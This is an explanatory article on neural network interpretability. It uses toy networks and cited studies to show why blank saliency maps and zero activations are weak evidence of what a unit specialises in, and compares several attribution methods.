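# Inferring what a neural network unit specialises in from blank saliency maps and sparse activations

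## Units, saliency maps and the claim that a unit is specialised

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent. The simplest hope is that a single number represents something a person can name, and sometimes one does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers examined language networks neuron by neuron and found some neurons that tracked quotation marks, line length or brackets, though nobody had trained the networks to develop them.

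A unit is specialised in a feature if it represents that feature and responds to it reliably. People often infer specialisation from blank saliency maps or zero outputs. A saliency map scores how sensitive a unit is to each part of an input. If a unit's maps are blank for one set of images and full of structure for another, people conclude that the unit has specialised in whatever the second set has in common. If a unit outputs zero most of the time, they conclude that it must be reserved for something rare. Whether either conclusion follows depends on what the map and the zero output measure.

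### Units and their activations

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count as a unit any scalar function of a network's input, meaning anything that yields one number per input. A single neuron is the plainest case. It multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a learned constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

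This sum z is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then passes z through a nonlinearity, and the result is its activation, a. In image networks the usual nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

a = ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

A ReLU neuron with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and bias −1 has a pre-activation and an activation of 1 on the input (1, 0), and both are 5 on (3, 0). On (0, 1) the pre-activation is −2 and the activation is 0, so the neuron is silent. The ReLU discards the size of a negative pre-activation, so −0.01 and −50 both give zero. Some nonlinearities do not set negative pre-activations to zero. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) used "leaky" ReLUs, which let through a small fraction of a negative pre-activation, in one large image network. For such units, "silent" has to mean "below some stated threshold".

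A convolutional layer applies each filter, a small set of weights, at every position of an image, so one filter produces a whole grid of activations, called a channel. The textbook chapter *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, from Deep Learning with Python, uses a small cats-versus-dogs network whose first convolutional layer has 32 channels of 178 × 178 positions and whose last has 512 channels of 7 × 7. Treating a channel as one unit requires reducing its grid to one number, typically the mean or the maximum. After a ReLU, each of these is zero exactly when every position is zero. Otherwise they can differ a lot. If only one position in a 7 × 7 grid is active, the mean is 1/49 of the maximum, so under the same threshold the channel can be silent by the mean and active by the maximum.

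A unit can also be a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations using a few active features from a very large set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Like the neuron above, each feature is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a bias, put through a ReLU. A decoder then approximately reconstructs the original activations from the features. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with the features' activations.

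The penalty drives most features to zero on most inputs. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 features on average were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word). In the largest SAE, that is less than one feature in 100,000. Training therefore makes SAE features inactive on almost all inputs, so we can't infer what a feature tracks from its inactivity alone.

### Saliency maps and activation maps

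Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the gradient saliency map its standard form. Their starting point was a classifier whose score for a class is a plain weighted sum of the pixels. There, the size of each pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network's score is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The same construction works with the activation a of any unit in place of the class score:

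M(i, j) = max over colour channels c of |∂a / ∂x(i, j, c)|

Here x(i, j, c) is the value of colour channel c at pixel (i, j), and the derivative is taken at the image being examined. Each entry of the map shows how fast the activation changes when that pixel changes slightly. Because of the absolute value, the map doesn't show whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the activation.

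For the two-input neuron, the saliency map is (2, 1) at both (1, 0) and (3, 0), although the activation is five times as high at (3, 0). This is because a saliency map measures sensitivity, not the strength of the response. At (0, 1) the map is blank, (0, 0), because the ReLU is flat below zero.

Simonyan and colleagues drew their maps for class scores, the units at the end of the network, but pointed out that gradient methods can visualise activity in any layer. For a hidden unit, Springenberg and colleagues describe running the image forward through the network and then propagating that single neuron's activation back to the pixels. The procedure is now routine. *DNNBrain* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) includes it in a toolbox for neuroscientists who compare networks with brains. The worked example in the toolbox's guide, *Saliency Image*, computes the map for unit 540 of the last layer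 of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. The same code can map a hidden unit if the layer name and unit number are changed.

An activation map is a picture of one channel's grid of activations. Unlike a saliency map, it comes from the forward pass alone. It has the dimensions of its layer, so a deep channel of the cats-versus-dogs network has a 7 × 7 activation map, whereas the saliency map of any unit in that network is 180 × 180, the size of the input. A bright spot in an activation map means that the filter's output was high at that position, while a bright pixel in a saliency map means that changing that pixel would change the chosen unit's activation.

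The plotting method also affects which channels look blank. The plotting code in *Deep Learning with Python* rescales each channel by its own mean and standard deviation, unless the channel is zero throughout. A channel whose largest activation is 0.001 can therefore look as vivid as one that reaches 10, and a blank channel in such a grid is one that is exactly zero at every position.

### From a blank map to a specialised unit

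If a unit's saliency map is blank for the inputs in group A but not for those in group B, the inference is that the unit has specialised in B, or in some feature that B has and A lacks.

A similar argument appears in Deep Learning with R's *Interpreting what convnets learn*, the R-language version of the same textbook chapter. It feeds the network one picture of a cat and plots every channel of every layer. More filters come out blank in deeper layers, and the chapter's explanation is that "the pattern encoded by the filter isn't found in the input image". This explanation starts from a filter that encodes a pattern and concludes that the pattern is absent, whereas the argument from blank maps to specialisation uses the blanks to work out what the pattern is. Both assume that the filter encodes a single pattern and that a blank map means the pattern is absent, which one cat picture cannot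 establish. When a channel stays blank on many different inputs, practitioners instead suspect that it is dead, often because the learning rate was too high during training.

*CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili, 2026) is an applied example from medical imaging. The study trained a small convolutional network to sort cross-sectional scans of the retina into four classes (normal, drusen, which are small deposits under the retina, and two other conditions). The network classified 95.03% of 10,933 test scans correctly. Sherifi and colleagues then displayed the maps of 16 filters from each of the eight convolutional layers, 128 in all, and found none that was uniformly inactive. They described the maps from the two deepest layers as "sparse, high-level activation patterns" and considered the progression across layers consistent with increasingly abstract features.

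These were activation maps. The group also used Grad-CAM to make saliency maps, but only for eight scans, and for the predicted class score rather than individual filters. All eight scans came from one disease class because the test files were in class order and the group sampled from the first ten batches. The group acknowledges this and limits its interpretation of the saliency maps accordingly.

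The count of inactive filters is based on only 128 of the network's 960 convolutional filters, about 13%, and the coverage is uneven. The 16 filters shown from each layer are half of each of the first two layers, but only a sixteenth of each of the last two, which have 256 filters each. According to the textbook account, blanks should appear in the deep layers, where the coverage is lowest. If 13 of the 256 filters in one of those layers were blank, a random draw of 16 would miss all of them about 42% of the time.

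It also matters where the group read the values. In this network, a normalisation step and a ReLU follow each convolution, and "from the eight convolutional layers" could describe values read before or after the ReLU. Before the ReLU, a filter's output is hardly ever zero everywhere, whatever the filter has learned. "Sparse" here seems to mean that few positions within a map are bright. This differs from a filter being inactive on most scans, which the display could not have shown because it had only one map per filter.

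The group infers "high-level" from "sparse" based on how the maps look, though its wording is cautious. None of this is evidence against the classifier.

### Four claims of rising strength

"This unit is specialised in drusen" can mean several things. Imagine one channel in the deepest layer of the retinal network, and four statements about it:

1. The channel responded to this scan.
2. It responds more to scans with drusen than to scans without.
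3. It detects drusen reliably.
4. The network uses it to recognise drusen.

Each statement can be true while the next is false. The inference from blank maps starts with observations like statement 1, collected over two groups, and tends to end with a claim worded like statement 3 or 4.

One forward pass is enough to determine a unit's response to a single input. Anyone who can compute a saliency map can also read the unit's activation, which shows the response more directly.

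Selectivity is a measured difference in a unit's response between groups of inputs. Establishing it requires activations from many labelled inputs in each group, including those that make poor illustrations, and the difference must be large compared with the variation within each group. The groups must also not differ in some other way that could explain the result. For example, if the drusen scans came from a scanner that produces brighter images, a channel that responds to brightness would look selective for drusen.

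Reliable detection requires more than a difference in averages, because a detector can fail in two ways. It can miss scans that have drusen, which lowers its recall, or respond to scans that have none, which lowers its precision. The retinal network's drusen output had much higher recall than precision, even though it was trained on drusen labels. According to counts from Sherifi and colleagues, the network labelled 852 of the 887 drusen scans "drusen", a recall of 96%. It gave the same label to 285 scans of other kinds, so a quarter of its drusen labels were wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues apply a similar standard to explanations of units, saying that a good explanation should describe which inputs activate a unit strongly and which do not.

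Even deciding whether an abstract feature is present can be hard. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate, on a scale from 0 to 3, how well the text that activated an SAE feature matched the proposed description. This helps assess precision but not recall, because the model did not rate texts that failed to activate the feature.

The claim that the network uses a unit is causal, so testing it requires an intervention. A researcher changes the unit's activation, for instance by setting it to zero (an ablation), and measures the effect on the output. In the retinal case, if the network uses the unit to detect drusen, ablating it should lower the drusen score on drusen scans more than it lowers the other scores. Templeton and colleagues likewise treat a feature's influence on behaviour as a separate question, after showing that the concept is present when the feature is active.

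In an example from Barez and colleagues, a neuron corresponds to "blue" if it is strongly active on the word, stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts when someone manipulates it. The second condition is the hardest to check because it covers every other input. Neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer, a property called polysemanticity. If neither group A nor group B contains a neuron's second concept, comparing the two groups will not reveal it.

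## What a blank map says about one unit and one input

Comparing groups of inputs requires interpreting each individual map. By the chain rule, the plain gradient map for a unit in a ReLU network is blank whenever the unit is silent on that input. The map can also be blank when the unit is active, even at its maximum activation.

### The gradient as a sum over open paths

In a network of fully connected ReLU layers, let W_kj be the weight from unit j in one layer to unit k in the next. Let g_k be unit k's gate, which is 1 if the unit's pre-activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. The chain rule gives the sensitivity of unit k to input x_i:

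∂a_k/∂x_i = g_k · Σ_j W_kj · ∂a_j/∂x_i

Each derivative on the right has the same form one layer further down. Substituting until only the inputs remain gives

∂a_k/∂x_i = Σ over paths from x_i to k of (product of the weights on the path) × (product of the gates on the path)

A path passes through one unit in each layer. Its gates multiply to 1 if every unit on it is active and to 0 if even one is silent. Before the map discards the sign, then, each entry is the total weight of the open paths from that input to the unit. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) proves this for the summed outputs of a last layer; for a single unit, the sum runs only over the paths that end there. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) calls the open gates and paths for a given input its active sub-network. *GLAI* (2025) writes the network's output in the same way, with each open path contributing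 its weight times the input value where it starts. (A bias fits this scheme as a weight on an extra input that is always 1.)

In a network with ten layers of 100 units, 10²⁰ paths lead from one input to the last layer. If half the units in every layer are active, about one path in a thousand is open, which still leaves roughly 10¹⁷. A wide network is therefore unlikely to produce a blank map by closing paths one at a time. Usually something blocks them all at once, such as the unit's own gate or a whole layer that is inactive in the part of the image the unit receives. Otherwise, the map is blank because the weights of the open paths cancel.

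Convolutional networks need two more rules, which Simonyan and colleagues set out. A convolution sends the backward signal through a flipped copy of the same filter. A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, sends the signal back to the position that held that value and gives every other position zero.

### A silent ReLU unit always has a blank map

Every path from the input to a ReLU unit ends at the unit's own gate, which is the derivative of its ReLU. If the unit is silent, the gate is 0, so the product along every path is 0 and the map is blank, regardless of the rest of the network. The derivative is undefined when the pre-activation is exactly zero, but software normally uses 0 there, so the map is still blank. A blank map for a silent ReLU unit therefore gives no information beyond the unit's zero activation.

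The converse fails, and a network with three units is enough to show it:

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
u = ReLU(2h + 0.5)
v = ReLU(2h − 0.5)

| Input | h | u | Map of u | Pre-activation of v | v | Map of v | Gradient of v's pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0 | 0.5 | (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.9 | (2, 2) | −0.1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2.5 | (2, 2) | 1.5 | 1.5 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

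At (0.2, 0.3), the maps of u and v are identical, although u is active and v is silent. The inputs connect to both units only through h. Because h is silent, no signal from the input reaches either unit, even though the gate of u is open.

At (0.6, 0.6) the unit v is again silent with a blank map, but its pre-activation is only −0.1. Because h is now active, the pre-activation has a gradient of (2, 2). Raising x₁ from 0.6 to 0.7 takes v from 0 to 0.1, whereas the same step from (0.2, 0.3) would leave v's pre-activation at −0.5. The map of v is blank in both cases, so it doesn't show that v is close to activating at only one of the two inputs.

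A unit can have a blank map on many inputs without being silent on any of them. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Unit v is silent on about 72% of them, and its map is blank on the same inputs. Unit u has a blank map on 50% of them but is never silent, because its activation cannot fall below 0.5. Counting blank maps as silence would give the right result for v but wrongly suggest that u is silent half the time.

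### Saturation: blank at full activation

In the toy network, u's map is blank where u is at its minimum. A map can also go blank at a unit's maximum. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this one-input function as their example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues say this violates a basic requirement, which they call sensitivity. If an input and a reference input differ in one feature and the network's output differs between them, that feature should receive a non-zero score. Here the output is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at the reference x = 0, but the gradient at x = 2 gives the feature a score of zero.

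A gradient saliency map can be blank even when no gate is closed. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is constant for x ≥ 1, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero. Both ReLUs are active there, but their paths have weights 1 and −1, which cancel.

Saturation is worse than ordinary noise because it can reverse the conclusion drawn from blank maps about what a unit specialises in. For example, a unit's output might rise with x, the amount of drusen in a retinal scan, until x reaches 1, and then stay flat. Scans with faint drusen (x between 0 and 1) would give non-blank maps, while scans with obvious drusen (x above 1) would give blank ones. If group A contains the obvious cases and group B the faint ones, the maps suggest that the unit specialises in B, although it responds most strongly to A.

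Smooth functions also saturate, though their gradients only come close to zero. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The function rises by about 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its gradient falls from 5 to about 0.034. If gradients below 0.05 were treated as blank, a feature responsible for practically all of the response would count as having no effect.

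Saturation can also occur after a hidden unit, so a blank map for a later unit is not evidence that the earlier units feeding it are inactive. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes a hidden unit y = 2x whose value a later step caps at 1. (The paper prints the cap as a maximum, but the behaviour it describes requires min(y, 1).) At x = 1, the hidden unit has a value of 2 and a gradient of 2, so its own map isn't blank. The capped output's map is blank, because its gradient is zero with respect to both x and y.

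### Silence can carry information

An input can affect a unit even when the map is blank and the unit's activation is zero. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), the first paper on the attribution method DeepLIFT, argues that "a ReLU that does not fire can still carry information". Its example is a small network with two inputs, both 0 in the reference case, where a hidden ReLU has an activation of 2 and the output is 0.5. When both inputs are −1, they switch the hidden ReLU off, which cuts the output by four fifths to 0.1, yet both gradients are zero. One set of weights that gives these numbers is a hidden unit ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 2) and an output of 0.1 plus 0.2 times that unit.

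DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on the reference input, so it assigns a third of the 0.4 drop to x₁ and two thirds to x₂. This result depends on the reference, because if the hidden unit had also been silent there, its activation would not have differed and DeepLIFT would have assigned nothing through it.

Shrikumar and colleagues also trained a convolutional network to pick out DNA sequences that contain both of two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. On a correctly classified sequence, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, but the gradient multiplied by the input missed GATA, even though the task required it. The hidden units were leaky ReLUs with a learned leak, so closed gates can't explain the miss. Max-pooling or saturation might, but the comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

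Some units are silent because the input contains something that suppresses them. According to *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and some positive drive, for instance from a unit that detects something else. The paper's example is an image classifier that can support the label "Irish setter" partly through the absence of another breed's snout.

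Suppose a ReLU unit is driven by setter-like fur and suppressed by spaniel snouts. It would output zero for a picture of a spaniel, because the snout pushes it below zero, and for a picture of a car, because nothing drives it. Both saliency maps would be blank, although suppression by spaniel snouts is half of what the unit specialises in. Hesse and colleagues point out that the two cases are indistinguishable after the ReLU. The pre-activation distinguishes them, since it would be strongly negative for the spaniel and near the unit's resting level for the car. To find what suppresses a neuron, Hesse and colleagues search for the input that makes its pre-activation as low as possible.

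### Flat regions

Saturated and silent units both have a region around the input in which the activation doesn't change, and the gradient there contains no information about anything outside that region. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with language models in mind, using the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2). At (0, 0) the pre-activation is −2, so the output and the gradient are both zero, but at (2.1, 0) the output is 0.1. A zero gradient at a point is therefore compatible with an effect at a distance. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a line of inputs, can also miss such an effect if the whole line lies in the flat region.

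Pramanik and colleagues call the step in this example small, but at 2.1 it is larger than the unit's distance from its threshold. The example proves that an effect can exist beyond the flat region, but not that realistic changes to an input would often reach it. How often they do has to be measured in each network.

One proposed remedy combines second derivatives with a test that masks a word and measures how the model's prediction changes. Second derivatives help when the activation function is smooth and the first derivative happens to be small. They don't help in an exactly flat ReLU region, where all higher derivatives are also zero. Only the masking test could detect an effect there, because it changes the input by a finite amount.

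### Activity that comes from biases

At (0.2, 0.3) the toy unit u has an activation of 0.5 and a blank map. The 0.5 is u's own bias. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show how to account for such activity exactly. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies every activation by k. It follows that the output equals the gradient times the input, summed over the input's entries. Srinivas and Fleuret then treat each bias as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1, which gives, for a network with biases b,

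f(x) = Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i) · x_i + Σ_j (∂f/∂b_j) · b_j

The terms of the second sum are the bias-gradients, and together with the input gradient they make up the full gradient. For u at (1, 1), the inputs contribute 2 + 2 = 4, the bias of h contributes 2 × (−1) = −2 and u's own bias contributes 0.5, for a total of 2.5. At (0.2, 0.3), the inputs and the bias of h contribute 0 because h is silent, and u's own bias contributes the whole 0.5.

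In a network of ReLUs, convolutions and pooling, an active unit with an exactly blank map gets all its activation from biases, because the input terms sum to zero. If the network has no biases of any kind, an active unit cannot have a blank map.

"Of any kind" matters because a layer can lack bias parameters and still have biases. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's values, also subtracts a running average, which acts as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that such implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones in practical networks. The retinal classifier described earlier has a normalisation step after every convolution, so biases could drive activity there whatever its bias parameters were.

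The decomposition doesn't distinguish an idle unit from a saturated one. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, Srinivas and Fleuret's method assigns the whole value of 1 to the outer bias and nothing to the input. The decomposition of u at (0.2, 0.3) has the same form. But u has been at 0.5 all along, whereas f reached 1 only because x rose from 0. Telling them apart requires moving the input and checking whether the activation falls.

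No refinement of the plain map would remove this limit. Around any one input, a ReLU network is a linear function, which for D inputs has D weights and one constant. A map with D entries can hold the weights but not the constant as well. Srinivas and Fleuret note that in the network w₁ · ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁, changing b₁ does not change the input gradient.

They also overlay the input term and the bias-gradients of every convolutional channel in one picture, called FullGrad. The exact sums are more useful than this picture for diagnosing one blank map, because FullGrad takes absolute values and rescales each channel's contribution to run from 0 to 1. The picture therefore shows where contributions are but not how much each one adds to the activation.

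### Blanks from pooling, targets, positions and displays

Max-pooling usually blanks out parts of a map. If a filter responds at 3.0 to one eye in a photograph and at 2.9 to the other, and both fall in the same pooling neighbourhood, the gradient goes only through the first eye. Yet removing that eye would lower the pooled value by only 0.1. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) describe how a small change to the input can switch a ReLU on or off or change which value max-pooling selects, making whole components of the map abruptly vanish or return. To address this, they soften these hard gates on the backward pass, which changes the saliency method but not the network.

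Pooling can also blank an entire map while the unit is active. A channel that computes ReLU(0.5 − h) at each position is highest where the lower unit h is inactive. If h is 0 at one position and 0.1 at the next, the channel's values are 0.5 and 0.4. Max-pooling keeps the 0.5, which comes only from the bias, and discards the position where the input had an effect.

The choice of target can also make a map blank. A classifier's last step is usually a softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities that sum to 1. With two classes, the gradient of the probability P is the gradient of the difference between the two scores multiplied by P(1 − P). At P = 0.9999 that factor is about 0.0001, so the map for the probability is about ten thousand times fainter than the map for the score difference. Simonyan and colleagues chose raw class scores for a different reason, which is that a class's probability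 can rise simply because the other scores fall. Shrikumar and colleagues also recommend the values before the final nonlinearity, but they note that an input that raises every class score equally has no effect on the probabilities, so a blank map for the probability is correct in that case.

Softmaxes inside a network cause the same problem. Language models use them to set how much each token attends to each earlier one. *AtP* (2024) found that gradients missed many important components when those components fed a saturated attention softmax. Its fix was to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

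A convolutional channel's map may be blank because the gradient was taken at a position where the filter is inactive. For example, if the filter is active only in a corner of a 7 × 7 grid, differentiating the centre gives a blank map even though the channel is active. Differentiating the channel's maximum avoids this, but each position depends only on a limited patch of the image, so the map covers only the patch for the most active position. Differentiating the mean includes all the positions but divides each one's gradient by 49, which can push the map below a fixed threshold.

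The remaining causes of a blank map are rounding and plotting. In 16-bit arithmetic, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and much smaller gradients round to zero. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels, so a map with one pixel at 1 and all the others at 0.001 appears as one white dot on black. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observed in *SmoothGrad* that a few pixels tend to have far higher gradients than the average, and that maps "may end up almost entirely black" unless the plotting code caps the outliers. They found a cap at the 99th percentile sufficient. If groups A and B share a colour scale, maps from A can also look blank because some map from B has a much larger maximum.

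### Smooth activations seldom give exact zeros

Many networks, including most language models, use smooth functions in place of the ReLU. One of the most common is the GELU, which multiplies the pre-activation z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its slope is Φ(z) + z·φ(z), where φ is the normal density. At z = −2 the activation is about −0.045 and the slope about −0.085. At z = −5 both are within a hundred-thousandth of zero, but neither is exactly zero. An exactly blank map is therefore unlikely. "Blank" needs a stated threshold, as "silent" does for a leaky ReLU.

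A GELU unit can also be silent without having a blank map, or have a blank map without being silent. At z = 0 its activation is exactly 0 but its slope is 0.5, so its map can still show structure. The slope is zero only near z = −0.75, where the activation reaches its minimum of about −0.17. An activation near zero can mean that z is either near 0 or far below it, so the pre-activation is the better record of what the unit is doing.

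### What to check, and in what order

Printing the map's largest absolute entry before diagnosing the network shows whether the map is really blank or only displayed that way. The code should also be checked for whether the target was a score or a probability, and whether it was one grid position or the whole channel.

After that, the checks are ordered from least work to most: reading the activation, reading the pre-activation, computing the pre-activation's gradient, and perturbing the input. For a ReLU unit with a blank map, the first three checks have the following possible results.

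| Activation | Pre-activation | Gradient of the pre-activation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | Same as the activation | Blank | The unit is active. Small changes to the input have no effect on it, because of saturation, bias-driven activity or pooling. |
| Zero | Just below zero | Not blank | A near miss. A small change to the input could activate the unit. |
| Zero | Far below zero | Not blank | The unit is firmly off, but the input still affects how far off. Something in it may be suppressing the unit. |
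| Zero | Below zero | Blank | The unit is off, and nothing upstream responds to small changes either. |

The natural scale for judging whether a pre-activation is just below or far below zero is the spread of the unit's own pre-activations over other inputs. A value of −0.1 is just below zero for a unit that ranges from −1 to 1 or from −50 to 50, but far below zero for a unit that ranges from −0.1 to 0.02, because it is the lowest value that unit reaches.

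Dividing the size of the pre-activation by the length of its gradient gives a second estimate, the approximate distance to the unit's threshold. For v at (0.6, 0.6), that is 0.1/√8, or about 0.035, which is exact here because no other gate changes on the way. The gradient's entries should keep their signs, because positive entries mark inputs whose increase would bring the unit closer to firing, and negative entries mark those whose increase would push it further away. For an active ReLU unit, the pre-activation's gradient adds nothing, since the gate is 1 and the activation's gradient is the same.

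Of the four checks, only perturbing the input can test the unit beyond a flat region, and the size of the perturbation has to vary. Moving x from 2 to 1.9 leaves f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 1, so the unit seems not to depend on its input, but moving x to 0 lowers the value to 0. If removing part of the input makes an active unit's activation fall, the unit was saturated or pooling had hidden a dependence. If removing part of the input makes a silent unit's pre-activation rise, that part was suppressing it. If no perturbation of any size changes an active unit's activation, the activation appears to be constant and can't be evidence of a feature in this input. A unit that stays silent throughout might be dead, but testing one input isn't enough to tell.

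Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, provide evidence from language models that gradients are no substitute for this last check. They replaced internal activations and compared the measured effects to the gradient's predictions. The errors came mainly from nonlinearities later in the network. Correcting for the curvature of the unit's own activation function made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%. They also propose a score for flagging unreliable estimates, which divides the leading error term by the gradient's prediction. When the prediction is zero, as it is for every pixel in an exactly blank map, they set the score to infinity, so their procedure always flags the component for a closer look.

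Perturbations can also mislead, because blacking out or blurring part of an image usually produces something unlike anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey warn that the network is extrapolating on such images. When Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out pixels in images given to a large classifier, removing random pixels changed the output about as much as removing the pixels that several saliency methods ranked highest, because the black dots themselves confused the network. Replacing a patch with one from another real image is less disruptive than blacking it out, though it can introduce new features. A sensible control is to make the same kind of change in a part of the image that should not matter. If the unit reacts as strongly to the control as to the change of interest, it is probably reacting to the edit itself.

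## How the choice of saliency method changes what is blank

Many published saliency maps come from methods other than the plain gradient. These methods change the backward pass, average over several inputs or cover parts of the image, and each can return a blank map for different reasons. For the same unit and input, one method can therefore produce a blank map while another produces a detailed one.

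Three small cases separate the methods:

- The saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where f is at its maximum of 1.
- The unit w = ReLU(1.5 − h) at (1, 1), where h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) as in the earlier toy network. The input suppresses w, whose activation is 0.5 here and 1.5 when h is silent.
- The near miss v = ReLU(2h − 0.5) at (0.6, 0.6), which is silent with a pre-activation of −0.1.

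### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation discard negative signals

Let s be the signal that reaches a ReLU from above on the backward pass, and z the ReLU's pre-activation on the forward pass. The rules differ in when they let s through:

plain gradient: s if z > 0, otherwise 0
DeconvNet: s if s > 0, otherwise 0
guided backpropagation: s if z > 0 and s > 0, otherwise 0

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used DeconvNet to project a hidden activation back to the pixels. They set every other activation in the layer to zero. Then, at each layer, they returned pooled values to the positions that had held the maximum, applied a ReLU and then applied the flipped filters. They used the backward ReLU to keep the reconstructed activations positive, like the real ones. Springenberg and colleagues added the forward gate to get guided backpropagation.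 They wanted to block negative signals, which come from neurons that lower the chosen unit's activation.

DeconvNet does not use the forward gates, so its map for a silent unit depends on the value the backward pass starts from. Zeiler and Fergus start from the unit's activation, which makes a silent unit's map blank. Code that starts from 1 gives v a map of (2, 2) at every input, including (0.2, 0.3), where no upstream unit responds.

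Guided backpropagation has the opposite problem with w. Its map at (1, 1) is blank, although w is active there and its plain gradient is (−1, −1). The signal reaching h is −1, and the rule discards negative signals. DeconvNet's map is blank for the same reason. Units that respond to the absence of something are especially prone to this, because their input acts on them through negative weights.

A single input can also be blank in an otherwise detailed map. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). At (3, 1) the output is 1, and raising x₂ lowers it, but DeconvNet and guided backpropagation give x₂ a score of zero for all values of x₁ and x₂.

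Guided backpropagation can give a blank map for one network and a non-blank map for another that computes the same function. For x ≥ 0, the formulas 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) always give the same output. In the first, x scores 0 everywhere, because the gradient reaching the ReLU is negative and guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to 0. In the second, the method discards the negative gradient reaching ReLU(x − 1) but keeps the positive one reaching ReLU(x), so x scores 1 for every x > 0, even at x = 2, where the true gradient is 0. A blank guided backpropagation map is therefore weak evidence about what a unit responds to.

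### Multiplying by the input, and integrated gradients

Gradient times input scores each input as x_i · ∂a/∂x_i, so it is blank wherever the plain gradient or the input is zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. Preprocessing changes which pixels are blanked this way. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from each picture, so a zero in their inputs means that the pixel equals its training average, not that it is black.

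Integrated gradients also multiply by the input, but they use gradients from a whole line of inputs. The line runs from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂a(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2, the point on the line is 2α. The gradient there is 1 while 2α < 1 and 0 afterwards, so the integral is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). The scores always sum to the difference between the activations at the input and the baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

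Software replaces the integral with an average over m points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. Their formula uses the gradient at the end of each step. For f, that gives a score of 0.9 with 20 steps and 0.993 with 300. With two steps, the points are x = 1 and x = 2, the gradient is zero at both, and the map is blank. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend always comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in activations, which catches this error.

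The baseline determines what counts as absence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image for an object classifier. A low score isn't enough, because an adversarial image, one altered imperceptibly to change the network's output, could score zero for "elephant" and still contain plenty of signal. A drawback of a black baseline is that any black pixel in the input equals its baseline value and so gets an attribution score of exactly zero.

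If the unit's activation doesn't change anywhere along the line, the map is blank. Moving the baseline for f from 0 to 1.5 makes its map blank, because f is 1 everywhere from 1.5 to 2. The near miss v is silent all the way from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.6), so its map is blank too. A silent unit's map is not blank if the unit is active at the baseline, because the scores must then sum to minus its baseline activation. Those scores show which inputs switched the unit off.

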